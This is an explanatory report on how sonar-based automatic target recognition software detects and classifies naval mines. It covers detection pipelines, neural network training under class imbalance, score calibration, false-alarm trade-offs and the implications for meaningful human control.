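# Automatic target recognition in naval mine hunting and meaningful human control

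## Mine hunting at sea and the part given to software

A sea mine is an explosive device that a navy or an armed group leaves in the water to sink or damage ships and submarines. Mines cost little, stay dangerous for years, and can be laid from almost any vessel. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that a crew could push them off the back of a speedboat. Clearing mines takes far longer than laying them. Navies call this work mine countermeasures (MCM), and NATO's doctrine for maritime operations, *AJP-3.1*, states that "one never really knows if all mines are cleared".

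That doubt causes much of the harm. Scott Savitz, the engineer interviewed in RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), said that "the number of mines you need to create an effective minefield is zero", because shipping companies stay away if they merely believe in the threat. In *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force*, retired Italian sailors Vianello and Giorguli add that even a field of old mines requires a navy to commit specialised equipment and formally verify that the water is clear before trade can safely resume.

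### Sweeping and hunting

Specialists classify mines by where they sit and what sets them off. A moored mine floats below the surface on a cable attached to an anchor. A bottom mine rests on the seabed, usually in shallow water, and a drifting mine moves with the current at or near the surface. Contact mines explode when a hull strikes them. In the classic design, which dates from 1866, the impact breaks a glass tube inside a metal horn, releasing a liquid that completes an electrical circuit. Influence mines instead have sensors that respond to the magnetic field, noise or change in water pressure that a passing ship produces. According to the US National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000), designers can set them to distinguish between types of vessel or to delay before detonating. Most bottom mines are influence mines. MCDOA's *Development of Minewarfare* explains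 that bottom mines also tend to carry more explosive than moored ones because they do not have to float.

A navy can clear mines in two ways. Minesweeping clears them in bulk, using gear towed by a ship or helicopter. Cutting gear severs the cables of moored mines, which then float to the surface, where divers can destroy them. Other gear imitates a ship's magnetism and noise so that influence mines go off harmlessly. Mine hunting means searching for mines one by one with sensors, then confirming and disposing of each. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine publication *Barriers, Obstacles, and Mine Warfare for Joint Operations* (2016) rates hunting as less risky for crews, more thorough, and more likely to find the mines that are there. Sweeping influence mines also requires a signal that suits their particular sensors and settings, which the crew may not know.

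Navies still need sweeping as well as hunting. Hock writes in *The Belgian – Dutch replacement MCM programme* that a navy must in principle do both before it can declare an area free of mines with limited remaining risk. Recognition software applies almost entirely to hunting, because hunters must decide whether each object on the seabed is a mine. Sweeping cuts a mine's mooring cable or sets the mine off without anyone having to recognise it first.

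### How sonar draws the seabed

Light fades within metres in murky coastal water and radio waves barely penetrate the sea, so mine hunters search with sound. A side-scan sonar sends a short pulse out to each side of its track, in a fan-shaped beam that is narrow from front to back and tall from top to bottom. Echoes from the nearest seabed return first and those from the farthest return last, and the sonar plots their strength in that order as a single line of light and dark points. The vehicle then moves forward a little, sends another pulse and adds another line. Thousands of lines make a picture. Maritime Magazines described one vehicle-mounted sonar that images a strip of seabed about 100 metres wide.

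The picture gets coarser towards its edges because the beam spreads with distance. A beam half a degree wide covers about 26 centimetres of seabed at 30 metres and about 87 centimetres at 100 metres. A mine one metre across therefore spans nearly four beam-widths at 30 metres but barely more than one at 100 metres, where it may be indistinguishable from other objects.

A longer sonar array would narrow the beam, but a small vehicle cannot carry one. Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) simulates a longer array instead. The vehicle records the echoes of many successive pulses as it travels, and a processor adds them together, correcting for the vehicle's position at each pulse, as though one very long array had received them all. If the real array has length *L*, the sound has wavelength *λ* and the object lies at range *R*, the object stays inside the spreading beam while the vehicle travels roughly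 *Rλ/L*, which is the length of the artificial array. Because the sound travels both out and back, an array of that length resolves detail of about *Rλ* divided by twice its length, or *L*/2. This resolution does not depend on range, because a more distant object stays in the beam for more pulses, which offsets the blurring caused by distance. The processor must know how the vehicle moved between pulses to within a fraction of a wavelength, which at the frequencies used for mine hunting means a millimetre or so.

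*Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance* (Dugelay, Williams and colleagues, 2019) credits this even sharpness with drastically improving automatic target recognition (ATR), the software that finds and labels suspected mines in sonar data.

In either kind of image, a mine tends to appear as a bright patch with a dark one behind it. The bright patch appears because the mine's hard case returns more sound to the sonar than the surrounding sand does. The dark patch is an acoustic shadow, where the case has blocked sound from reaching the seabed. For a sonar at height *H* above a flat seabed and an object of height *h* at horizontal distance *r*, similar triangles give a shadow length of *rh*/(*H* − *h*). The Manta, an Italian influence mine for shallow water, is 98 centimetres across and 47 high. When the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed and 50 metres away horizontally,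 the Manta's shadow is nearly two and a half metres long, about five times the mine's height. Analysts rely on shadows because the echo may amount to only a few bright points, while the shadow shows the object's profile and lets them calculate its height.

The method can miss mines buried in mud, which cast no shadow, and modern mines with sound-absorbing coatings or odd shapes. Rippled sand is also a problem because each ridge casts a shadow in which a mine can disappear. Dugelay and colleagues found that ripples visibly lowered the estimated chance of detection across parts of one survey. Their remedy was to have the vehicle turn and run along the ridges, where it would record fewer shadows.

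### One object, four decisions

Suppose that a Manta lies in a shipping channel and that an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) searches the channel in parallel tracks.

The first decision is detection, in which an operator working by eye, or ATR, marks the bright patch and its shadow as a contact, meaning an object that deserves attention. Overlapping tracks may produce several marks for the same object, which another program then merges. In an example from Dugelay and colleagues, 13 marks are reduced to six contacts, of which four are real targets and two are false alarms. A false mark leads to a second look. Missing a mine is much more serious, because every later step works from the list of contacts and nobody goes back for an object that isn't on it. A mine can also be missed because the sonar never covered it. Planners space the tracks according to the sonar's expected range, and where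 the actual range is shorter, unsearched gaps that mine hunters call "holidays" remain between the tracks.

The next step is classification, which means judging from sonar whether the contact is mine-like. In most navies an operator still does this, based on the contact's size, outline and shadow. The operator usually works from the same image, perhaps with a second pass from another angle. Dismissing the Manta as a rock has the same result as never having seen it. Mistaking a rock or an oil drum for a mine sends a vehicle or a diver to inspect rubbish, and on some seabeds this happens repeatedly. US planners put a seabed in their worst class for clutter, the rocks and debris that resemble mines, when it holds more than 40 mine-like objects per square nautical mile. An enemy can add to the number by dropping empty barrels. Commander Herman Lammers, the director of NATO's mine warfare centre,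 said in Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges* that the more objects a search finds, the longer proper classification takes.

Identification establishes what the mine-like contact is. A diver or a vehicle with a camera must first find the object again, using a position that another vehicle recorded and that includes that vehicle's accumulated navigation error. A person then looks at the pictures and decides what the object is, for example a Manta mine. Wrongly calling a mine harmless at this stage is worse than overlooking it, because the records then show that a person has checked the object. Identification may be impossible for buried mines. Lammers said that the few sonars able to penetrate the seabed allow a crew to classify a buried object but not to identify it.

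The last step, neutralisation, destroys the mine or makes it harmless. American doctrine lists remotely controlled vehicles, divers and trained marine mammals as the means. The Belgian and Dutch navies have chosen two remotely operated vehicles, a reusable one for identification and a disposable one for the explosion. Blowing up an oil drum by mistake wastes a charge and some hours, which is less serious than leaving a damaged but live mine in the channel because the operator believed it was dead.

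After the four steps, commanders decide whether ships may now use the channel, a decision no sensor can make. They know that some mines may remain, and according to NATO doctrine, complete clearance may not be practical. If they open the channel while it is still unsafe, a ship may sink or need months of repairs.

### Taking the crew out of the minefield

For decades a crew did all this from a ship that had to enter the suspected minefield. Builders used wood or fibreglass so that the hull would not set off magnetic mines, but Savitz still describes mine-clearing craft as "perfect targets" because they move in predictable patterns and can barely defend themselves. Hock lists low transit speed and the risk to personnel among their faults. Belgium and the Netherlands have therefore ordered twelve new vessels with about 100 drones between them. Each vessel stays outside the danger area and sends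 drones in. Before the first delivery, Hock predicted that each vessel would find mines at least twice as fast as an existing ship.

The United States has gone further in the Gulf, where it has given up its dedicated minehunting ships. In September 2025 the U.S. Navy (2025) held a final ceremony in Bahrain for the last of four *Avenger*-class minehunters, wooden-hulled ships that had served for more than three decades. Littoral combat ships, which are larger general-purpose vessels, are taking over the task with uncrewed vehicles and sensors intended to keep the ship farther from the mines. *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines* (Ceder, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the navy had four *Avengers* left, all in Japan. The new ships have metal hulls, and The War Zone's *Navy’s Avenger Class Mine Hunters Have Left The Middle East For Good* questions how close they can safely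 come to mines. A navy that must keep its ships farther away depends more on the vehicles and on the people or software that interpret their data.

On a crewed minehunter, operators can watch the sonar as the ship advances and stop for another look. A submerged vehicle has no link fast enough to send its images back, so it stores them for people to review after its recovery, a process navies call post-mission analysis. The next vehicle may already be on its way back while they work. At three knots, a vehicle that images a strip 100 metres wide covers roughly half a square kilometre an hour. If each pixel is five centimetres across, an hour's images contain more than 200 million pixels, nearly all of them showing empty seabed. At the threshold of the worst clutter class, they would also contain six or seven mine-like objects.

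Lin, Myrick and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory warned in *The Environmental Post-Mission Analysis System* (2009) that downloaded data could easily overwhelm operators and that analysis might fall behind. The number of vehicles has grown since then. The delay also matters to commanders. In a paper on how to assess sets of uncrewed mine-hunting vehicles, Habonneau treats post-mission analysis as one of the factors that determine how long a mission takes. Software can shorten the delay. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group has a program that picks out objects of interest once the data are ashore. A program that runs on the vehicle itself can also let the vehicle return to a suspicious object during the same dive.

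Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations*, described naval exercises off Portugal in September 2025 that involved more than 200 uncrewed systems. Up to six small German vehicles searched together. Some scanned the seabed with sensors while others swam to the targets and filmed them, so detection and identification took a single mission, which a Portuguese diving commander said was a first. The French team used an older method, in which a vehicle surveyed the seabed, analysts ashore evaluated the sonar data, and divers or remotely operated vehicles confirmed the suspected mines. A French officer said that human operators still did most of the classification, and expected AI on board the vehicles to be the next phase.

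The head of the German navy's uncrewed squadron also found that controlling so many systems took more coordination and more people than before. British sailors had to cool an overheating vehicle with blankets, and the French vehicle dropped out of the demonstration after a fishing boat ran into it. Such problems may pass as the equipment matures, but navies intend to hand the work of classification over to software. In spring 2026 the US Navy awarded the software company Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, under a project that Al-Monitor (2026) described as an effort to make mine detection faster, more accurate and less dependent on sailors.

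Deciding how much less dependent it should be is harder than the contract suggests. The most serious error comes at the start of the chain, when a program misses the Manta and no operator ever sees it. Having a person approve every detonation does not prevent that error, although neutralisation looks like the step that most needs a person because it ends in an explosion. Navies have to work out which of these decisions they can leave to software, and what a person must know and do about the others for human control to be meaningful. Meaningful human control requires people to be involved closely enough, and to know enough, to direct a system and answer for what it does.

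## How software recognises a suspected mine in sonar data

ATR is usually a chain of small programs, each working only on the output of the one before, so it can miss the Manta at several points. The programs turn echoes into an image, pick out the strong echoes, cut a small picture around each, and score how closely each picture resembles a mine. They then discard low-scoring pictures, merge repeated marks of the same object, and give the operator a list of contacts.

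### From echoes to patches

The distance to an object is the speed of sound times the echo's travel time, divided by two because the sound goes out and back. At 1,500 metres a second, an echo that returns after 67 milliseconds comes from about 50 metres away. Finding the echo's direction takes several receivers in a row. Sound from directly to the side reaches them all at once, while sound from further forward reaches the front receiver slightly before the others. A program called a beamformer picks one point on the seabed, shifts each receiver's signal by the delay expected for that point, and adds the signals together. Echoes from that point reinforce each other, and most other sound cancels out. Repeating this for every point produces the image. In synthetic aperture sonar (SAS), the beamformer combines echoes from many pings the same way.

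A side-scan sonar builds its image line by line, forming a long strip. Steiniger, Groen and colleagues used side-scan images in *A study on modern deep learning detection algorithms for automatic target recognition* (2021), with each pixel covering 10 centimetres of seabed. They cut the strip into slightly overlapping squares so that an object at the edge of one square can appear whole in the next.

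Nearly all of the image shows empty seabed, and running a large neural network over all of it takes time and battery power. A fast first detector, or prescreener, therefore searches for places that reflect sound unusually strongly. Because gravel echoes more loudly than mud, the brightness limit should vary with the seabed. *Fusing Concurrent Orthogonal Wide-aperture Sonar Images for Dense Underwater 3D Reconstruction* (2020) describes a common way to do this, called constant false alarm rate detection. For each pixel, the program estimates the background from the neighbouring pixels, multiplies it by a constant, and marks the pixel if it exceeds the result.

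The method has a weakness where objects lie close together. Suppose the constant is ten and the program averages 32 neighbouring pixels, each with a brightness of 1. The limit is then 10, and a pixel with a brightness of 30 exceeds it. If one of the 32 neighbours belongs to another object and has a brightness of 100, the average rises to about 4.1 and the limit to about 41, so the same pixel fails. The program can therefore miss a mine next to a boulder or another mine.

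SAS also has more specialised first detectors. Williams (2015), in *Fast Target Detection in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, presented one that needs no labelled examples and also finds sand ripples and estimates their direction. For sonars that produce three-dimensional images, *New target detection algorithms for volumetric synthetic aperture sonar data* proposes searching for small volumes of strong echoes on or within the sediment, which greatly reduces the data the classifier has to process.

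The program then cuts a square patch from the image around each place the first detector marked. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, resized every patch to 256 by 256 pixels and stretched its brightness so that the darkest pixel became 0 and the brightest 255. Stretching the brightness makes it easier to compare patches from near and far, or from seabeds that return strong and weak echoes. It also removes the absolute strength of the echo, so the classifier cannot use it to tell a hard steel case from something softer.

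The classifier receives only the patches that the first detector passes on, so it cannot recover a mine that the detector missed. If the detector passes on 95 of every 100 mines, the whole chain can find at most 95.

### Templates and hand-designed features

Before neural networks became the dominant method, engineers specified what a mine should look like. One way was to use a template, a small picture of the highlight and shadow expected from a particular mine at a particular range and angle. Myers and Fawcett developed a version for SAS in *A template matching procedure for automatic target recognition* (2010). *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019) explains that their program first sorts the pixels into five levels, from bright echo through background to dark shadow, then measures how closely the resulting pattern matches the template. Engineers set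 the minimum similarity that counts as a detection.

Templates can be simulated instead of taken from recordings of real mines. In *Computer-aided detection and classification of minelike objects using template-based features*, Fawcett (2003) generated them by modelling how sound rays would strike a target at various ranges and angles. His program also avoided sorting pixels into highlight and shadow, which is error-prone in noisy images. But the method requires knowing the mine's shape beforehand, and an improvised mine, or one lying tilted in a hole, may match no template.

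Another approach was to choose measurements, called features, and train a simple classifier to combine them. Daniell, Petillot and Reed, in *Sonar Independent ATR*, calculated where boxes of many sizes would produce a highlight and a shadow, and took simple statistics of the brightness in each area. A Haar feature is cruder. It is the total brightness in one rectangle minus the total in the rectangle beside it. Sonar engineers adapted it by putting a long dark rectangle next to a small bright one. *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* calls the resulting detector very fast but prone to false positives. Any rule that requires both a highlight and a shadow also has trouble when the shadow is distinct but the highlight is not, which *S3Simulator* (2024) notes is often the case.

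### What a neural network learns instead

A neural network works out its own features from labelled patches. Mathematically it is a function *f* that turns a patch *x*, a grid of brightness values, into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

*p* = *f*(*x*; *θ*)

Here *θ* is the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which is a penalty for wrong scores. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a score *p* is −log *p* when the patch shows a mine and −log(1 − *p*) when it does not. With natural logarithms, a mine that scores 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a mine that scores 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. After each small batch of patches, an algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, then moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

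In a convolutional network, most of the parameters belong to small filters that slide over the patch. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge between light and dark, wherever it lies in the patch. Later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. Such a network can be tiny. One that Steiniger and colleagues trained has 517 parameters and works on patches of 47 by 47 pixels, which cover 4.7 metres of seabed on each side.

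A transformer divides the patch into pieces and calculates, for each piece, how much weight to give every other piece. Moore and colleagues point out that this makes it easier to learn relationships between distant parts of an image. A bright point and the far end of its shadow can lie many pixels apart. A transformer can relate them in a single layer, whereas a convolutional network may need several layers to combine information from both. Whether this makes transformers better at finding mines depends heavily on the training data.

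In *Mine-JEPA*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to sort patches of side-scan sonar images into background, mine-like contacts and other objects on the bottom. The mine-like label doesn't confirm that an object is a mine, so a camera or diver still has to identify it. The smaller of their two versions has 5.5 million parameters, which they consider practical for an underwater vehicle with limited computing power.

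### Training when nearly everything is clutter

Cross-entropy works poorly when mines are rare among the training patches. In the data that Moore and colleagues used to monitor training, there were 159 non-targets for every target, even though a first detector had already discarded the empty seabed. If a half-trained network gives all 160 patches a score of 0.1, it is right about the clutter but badly wrong about the mine. Each clutter patch adds only 0.105 to the loss, but together the 159 add 16.8, about seven times as much as the mine. Training therefore mostly adjusts the parameters to lower scores that are already low.

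Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, proposed a remedy for detectors of everyday objects in photographs, where the same imbalance arises. Let *q* be the score that the network gives to the correct answer, which is *p* for a mine and 1 − *p* for clutter. Cross-entropy is then simply −log *q*, and focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the answer improves:

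focal loss = −(1 − *q*)² log *q*

The exponent is adjustable, but Lin and colleagues got their best results with 2, and Moore and colleagues also use 2. In the example, the loss from the 159 clutter patches falls from 16.8 to 0.17, while the loss from the mine falls only to 1.87, about eleven times the clutter's total.

Engineers often give each class a fixed weight. Moore and colleagues use 0.25 for non-targets and 0.75 for targets, so an error on a target counts three times as much as an error on a non-target. Lin and colleagues define the same setting the other way round, so copying "0.25" from one program to another can reverse its effect. Moore and colleagues also removed some non-targets, or repeated some where there were too few, until the training set held about 30 non-targets for every 7 targets. These measures help the network learn what mines look like, but they distort its scores.

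### From scores to a list of contacts

The next program compares each patch's score with a threshold and drops the patches below it. A lower threshold keeps more mines but also sends more false alarms to the operator. Many classifiers use 0.5 by default, but Moore and colleagues warn that this can make a network trained with focal loss appear worse than it is. They instead report results at whichever threshold gave the best balance in the test, whereas a navy has to set its threshold before it knows which patches contain mines.

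One object can still produce several marks. When a small network slides across an image, neighbouring positions contain part of the same mine and all score highly. Steiniger and colleagues remove the duplicates by sorting the marks by score, keeping the highest, and ignoring every lower mark within a set distance of it. A larger distance removes more duplicates but may also delete a second mine close to the first. The same problem arises when the vehicle passes an object on two tracks, since its navigation error may exceed the gap between two real objects, and the operator may then see one contact where there are two mines.

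The remaining patches form the list, and each entry typically gives a position, a score and a cut-out of the image. The list leaves out patches that fell below the threshold, so an operator who wants to check those has to go back to the full sonar image.

### Detectors that work in one pass

Other programs have no separate first detector. YOLO, short for "you only look once", is a family of networks that take in a whole image and, in one calculation, produce boxes around objects and a score for each box. YOLOv3 lays three grids with different cell sizes over the image and proposes three boxes in every cell. In the set-up of Steiniger and colleagues, this produced 22,743 boxes per image, and the threshold then removed nearly all of them.

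Their study compared YOLOv3 with its predecessor, YOLOv2, and with the 517-parameter network, which they slid over the whole image. The training images came from two harbours and two stretches of sea, and the test images came from a lake with 55 labelled objects. When a box had to lie within one metre of the object, YOLOv3 detected 89.0 per cent of the objects and the small network 25.5 per cent. At two metres, the figures were 98.2 and 83.6 per cent, so the small network detected most objects but often placed the box more than a metre away. This error matters less if a person will look at the image than if a vehicle has to find the object again.

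The results do not show which design is better for hunting mines, because the "targets" included rocks, tyres and wrecks, and the small network had no first detector in front of it. All three programs raised false alarms on a pair of hillocks whose highlights and shadows resembled those of the training objects. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv3 needed nearly five seconds per image. The small network handled 44 images a second, which is an advantage on board a vehicle. *Sonar Image Datasets* (2025) describes a version of YOLOv7 that combines detail at several scales to improve underwater recognition.

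The two designs miss different mines. In a chain, a first detector that relies on strong echoes will drop a mine whose coating absorbs sound, even if its shadow is clear, and later stages cannot recover it. A one-pass detector can learn to respond to the shadow, but it learns only from the kinds of object that people labelled. In *External-Memory Networks for Low-Shot Learning of Targets in Forward-Looking-Sonar Imagery* (2021), Sledge, Toole and colleagues, most of them at US Navy laboratories, expected such detectors to fail on new types of target. They began instead with a network that marks anything standing out from the seabed. A second network compares each marked region with stored examples and can classify it as "unknown" when nothing matches, so that a person can label the object. Neither design can find a mine that the sonar never covered or that left no trace in the image.

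### What another look adds

A single image shows an object from one side. A cylindrical mine two metres long and half a metre wide casts a wide shadow when it lies broadside to the sonar and a narrow one when it lies end-on. A round mine such as the Manta looks much the same from every direction, unlike most rocks. A second pass from another angle can therefore distinguish mines from other objects when one image is not enough. A second pass helps less if a rock is shaped like a mine, because the rock may score highly from both angles. A program that treats the two scores as independent evidence would then overestimate the probability that the rock is a mine.

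Software can also compare echoes at different frequencies. High frequencies give finer detail, while low ones travel further and penetrate more sediment, and a metal shell may reflect the various frequencies differently from stone. Moore and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding this spectral information improved recognition. Splitting one sonar's band into parts makes the resolution of each part coarser, because the finest distance a sonar can resolve is the speed of sound divided by twice the bandwidth. The 45 kilohertz bandwidth used by Steiniger and colleagues can separate echoes about 1.7 centimetres apart, but half that bandwidth can only separate echoes at least 3.3 centimetres apart.

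The vehicle's records can also provide extra information. The Manta's shadow is twice as long at 100 metres as at 50, so a network that receives only the patch cannot directly tell a low object far away from a taller one nearby. In *Deep Learning Based SAS Image Classification with Supplementary Information of Imaging Geometry*, Warakagoda and Midtgaard therefore add the imaging geometry as an input.

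A vehicle can carry a forward-looking sonar for closer inspection, which images the area ahead in more detail but covers less ground. *Automatic Target Recognition for Mine Countermeasure Missions Using Forward-Looking Sonar Data* (2022) proposes a system that runs on board in nearly real time. A detector and a classifier process the images, and a map divided into cells combines nearby reports and filters out false ones. When the software finds something, the vehicle leaves its search pattern and manoeuvres around the object. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on recordings from earlier mine-hunting exercises. Sledge and colleagues use the many images that a forward-looking sonar takes of the same object as the vehicle approaches. Their program aligns successive images and combines their labels by vote, so that one bad image need not decide the result.

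### What a score of 0.8 means

Suppose that the Manta's patch scores 0.8. This ranks it above every patch that scored 0.7 and below those that scored 0.9 in resemblance to the mines in the network's training data. An operator can use that ranking to decide what to look at first. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a mine, because the last step of the calculation squeezes every result into the range from 0 to 1 without turning it into a probability.

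A classifier's confidence score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain that of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. They found that the accurate networks of the time often failed this test because their confidence scores were too high. *VOLTA* (2026) cites research in which a later design, the image transformer, combined high accuracy with good calibration.

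Focal loss also distorts the network's scores. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that a network that minimises it perfectly still ranks the classes correctly but gives scores that differ from the true probabilities. With two classes and an exponent of 2, their formula converts a score of 0.8 into a probability of about 0.98. The score is too low because focal loss decreases very little when an already good answer improves. Counting errors on mines three times as heavily raises the scores for mines, so a mine score of 0.8 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.93.

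The mix of training patches matters even more. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same effect in medicine, where studies often include a higher proportion of patients with a rare disease than a clinic would see. Bayes' rule corrects for it if mines and clutter each look as they did in training and only their proportions differ. The correction is easiest in odds, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows for clinical tests. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If the training set had 7 mines to 30 pieces of clutter but the ratio at sea is 1 to 159, the odds shrink by a factor of 37 to about 0.11 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.10.

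The table applies these corrections to the same patch, assuming a network that has minimised its loss perfectly.

| How engineers trained the network | Chance of a mine at 7 mines to 30 clutter | Chance of a mine at 1 mine to 159 clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Focal loss | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Focal loss, with errors on mines counted three times | 0.93 | 0.27 |

No real network is that perfect, so an operator cannot use the table to convert scores. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that their correction sometimes made calibration worse, especially with large networks and little data, because such networks learn to give extreme scores to their training examples. Mine hunting often combines large networks with little data.

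To correct the scores, Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a single number before converting it to a score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose the number that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training, and the ranking of contacts by score does not change. The method assumes that those examples resemble the ones the network will process in use. Checking the score of 0.8 directly would require roughly 100 patches with scores near 0.8, and at sea a diver or a camera would have to identify each one.

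Even a well-calibrated classifier needs correcting when the proportion of mines changes. If a channel holds no mines, for example, every patch that scores 0.8 is a false alarm. Engineers know the proportion in their training data, but not in an unsearched channel. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests a way of estimating the new proportion from the classifier's scores, and finds that the estimate gets worse as calibration does.

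## Missed mines, false alarms and the rarity of mines

During the 2026 clearance of the Strait of Hormuz, US forces located more than 200 mine-like objects, of which only 11 were mines. US officials gave the figures to Axios, and Sputnik's *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz* (2026) repeated them. Where mines are rare, even an accurate search reports far more harmless objects than mines, so these figures do not show that the sonar or its operators did badly. A navy that wants fewer false alarms usually has to accept a greater risk of missing a mine.

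### Counting the errors

ATR software can fail to report a mine, which is a miss, or report a piece of clutter as a mine, which is a false alarm. Detection probability, also called recall, is the share of the mines present that the software reports. Precision is the share of reported mines that are mines.

"False alarm rate" can mean either the share of clutter contacts that the software wrongly reports as mines or the number of false alarms per square kilometre of seabed. Suppose a first detector marks 1,590 pieces of clutter in a channel of 20 square kilometres, and the classifier reports 5 per cent of them, producing about 80 false alarms, or four per square kilometre. If engineers make the first detector more sensitive, it might mark another 1,590 pieces of clutter, all of which the classifier rejects. The rate per contact halves to 2.5 per cent, but the operator still has to deal with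 about 80 false alarms. The rate per square kilometre avoids this problem, but it rises on a rocky seabed, so a rate measured in one place is a poor guide to others.

Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and the probability of detection. *Use of a low-cost forward-looking sonar for collision avoidance in small AUVs* (2023) found that a more sensitive setting on a small underwater vehicle detected obstacles better but also reacted to boat noise. *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (2022) gives figures for software that searches radar images of the ground. One older method found 98 per cent of the targets at about 25 false alarms per square kilometre, but only 60 per cent at about one false alarm per eight square kilometres.

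The table shows the same trade-off for 10 mines among 1,590 clutter contacts, the same 1 to 159 ratio as in the data Moore and colleagues used to monitor training. The counts are averages, calculated by assuming that the scores of mines and clutter follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the middle threshold detects 95 per cent of the mines and reports 5 per cent of the clutter.

| Threshold | Mines reported | Mines missed | False alarms | Precision |
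|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 267 | 4% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 0.5 | 79.5 | 11% |
| High | 8.3 | 1.7 | 15.9 | 34% |

### Why most reports are false alarms

At the middle threshold, the software makes the right decision about 95 per cent of mines and 95 per cent of clutter, yet nearly nine in ten of its reports are wrong. It reports 9.5 of the 10 mines, but 5 per cent of 1,590 is 79.5, so the mines make up only 9.5 of 89 reports. If *d* is the detection probability, *f* the false alarm rate per contact and *m* the share of contacts that are mines, then

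precision = *dm* / (*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*))

When *m* is very small, precision depends mostly on how *f* compares with *m*. A program that still detected 95 per cent of the mines but reported 1 per cent of the clutter would raise 15.9 false alarms and have a precision of about 37 per cent. Raising the existing program's threshold to reach the same false alarm rate would cut detection to 83 per cent. Reaching that rate while still detecting 95 per cent of the mines would take a better classifier or more informative images.

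The same software looks much better on a balanced test set, only because mines make up a larger share of the objects. With 800 mines and 800 pieces of clutter, it would detect 760 mines and raise 40 false alarms, a precision of 95 per cent.

Published results need the same correction. Moore and colleagues tested their networks on images with about 30 pieces of clutter for every 7 targets. Their best network reached 92 per cent on the F1 score, which combines precision and detection probability. If both were 92 per cent, the false alarm rate per contact would be just under 2 per cent. At those rates, with 159 pieces of clutter per target, its precision would be only about 24 per cent. Kwon and colleagues reported that their networks found about 91 per cent of the mine-like contacts in a test of 86 patches. The public collection they used has 437 mine-like contacts and only 231 other bottom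 objects, whereas a survey would normally find more other objects than mine-like contacts.

Some common measures do not show this problem. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection probability against false alarm rate, and researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve. Neither the detection probability nor the false alarm rate depends on how rare mines are, so the area can be high even when most reports are false. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (2026) found high areas under the curve but low precision when the methods searched for small landmines in drone images of the full test area, partly because they reacted to markers that surveyors had placed on the ground.

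*Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) sorts the results by score and counts the false alarms that come before each landmine, a measure closer to an operator's experience. A comparable test for sea mines would count the rocks a crew has to inspect before it reaches the last mine.

### What hides a mine or imitates one

These calculations treat every mine as equally easy to find. At sea, detection probability varies with the mine, the seabed and the vehicle's path.

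Burial hides a mine's shadow and weakens its echo by an amount that depends on the sediment. In simulations for *Simulation and Testing Results for a Sub-Bottom Imaging Sonar* (2018), a cylinder buried a metre deep stood out clearly in fine silt. In medium sand, its echo was still at least ten times as strong as the background, but if the cylinder had been buried slightly less deeply, echoes arriving by indirect paths might have hidden it.

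Detection also depends on an object's shape. Zhang (2026), in *SCTD 3.0*, trained a recent YOLO network on SAS images of test objects in open water. At 240 kilohertz, average precision, which averages precision across all levels of recall, was 0.900 for rings and 0.423 for spheres. A ring's shadow has a distinctive hole, while a sphere's shadow has blurred edges. Spheres also sink easily into rippled sand, and the network confused them with small bright points on the seabed. The test objects were geometric shapes, not mines, but the result suggests that a single detection probability for "mines" can hide large differences between types.

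Marine growth produces clutter and can cover an object. In *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024), Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues measured its effect by inserting simulated objects into side-scan images. Their program estimates the height of the seabed, calculates how an object there would reflect sound and cast a shadow, and uses a neural network to make the result resemble the sonar's own images. It then runs ATR on images with objects inserted in many places to map the probability of detection. Detection was worse over marine growth than over flat seabed, and fell at longer range as shadows covered more of the image.

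The map also changed with the direction of the vehicle's approach, and Guerneve and colleagues concluded that a full assessment needs two passes at right angles. The vehicle can also drift off course or pitch in a swell. Navigation errors can alter an object's apparent size, and Zhang warns that tiny disturbances can blur an SAS image or ruin it.

False alarms come from anything that reflects sound the way a mine does. Mine-shaped rocks are one example, and *Sonar Image Datasets* also lists debris, patterned seabed and lingering echoes. Those who lay mines may also disguise them as harmless objects. Chacko and Grabert (2024) found in *Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images* that a neural network raised more false alarms than an experienced operator on the same task. A higher threshold for the network might have narrowed the gap, so the comparison is fair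 only if the network and the operator find the same share of mines.

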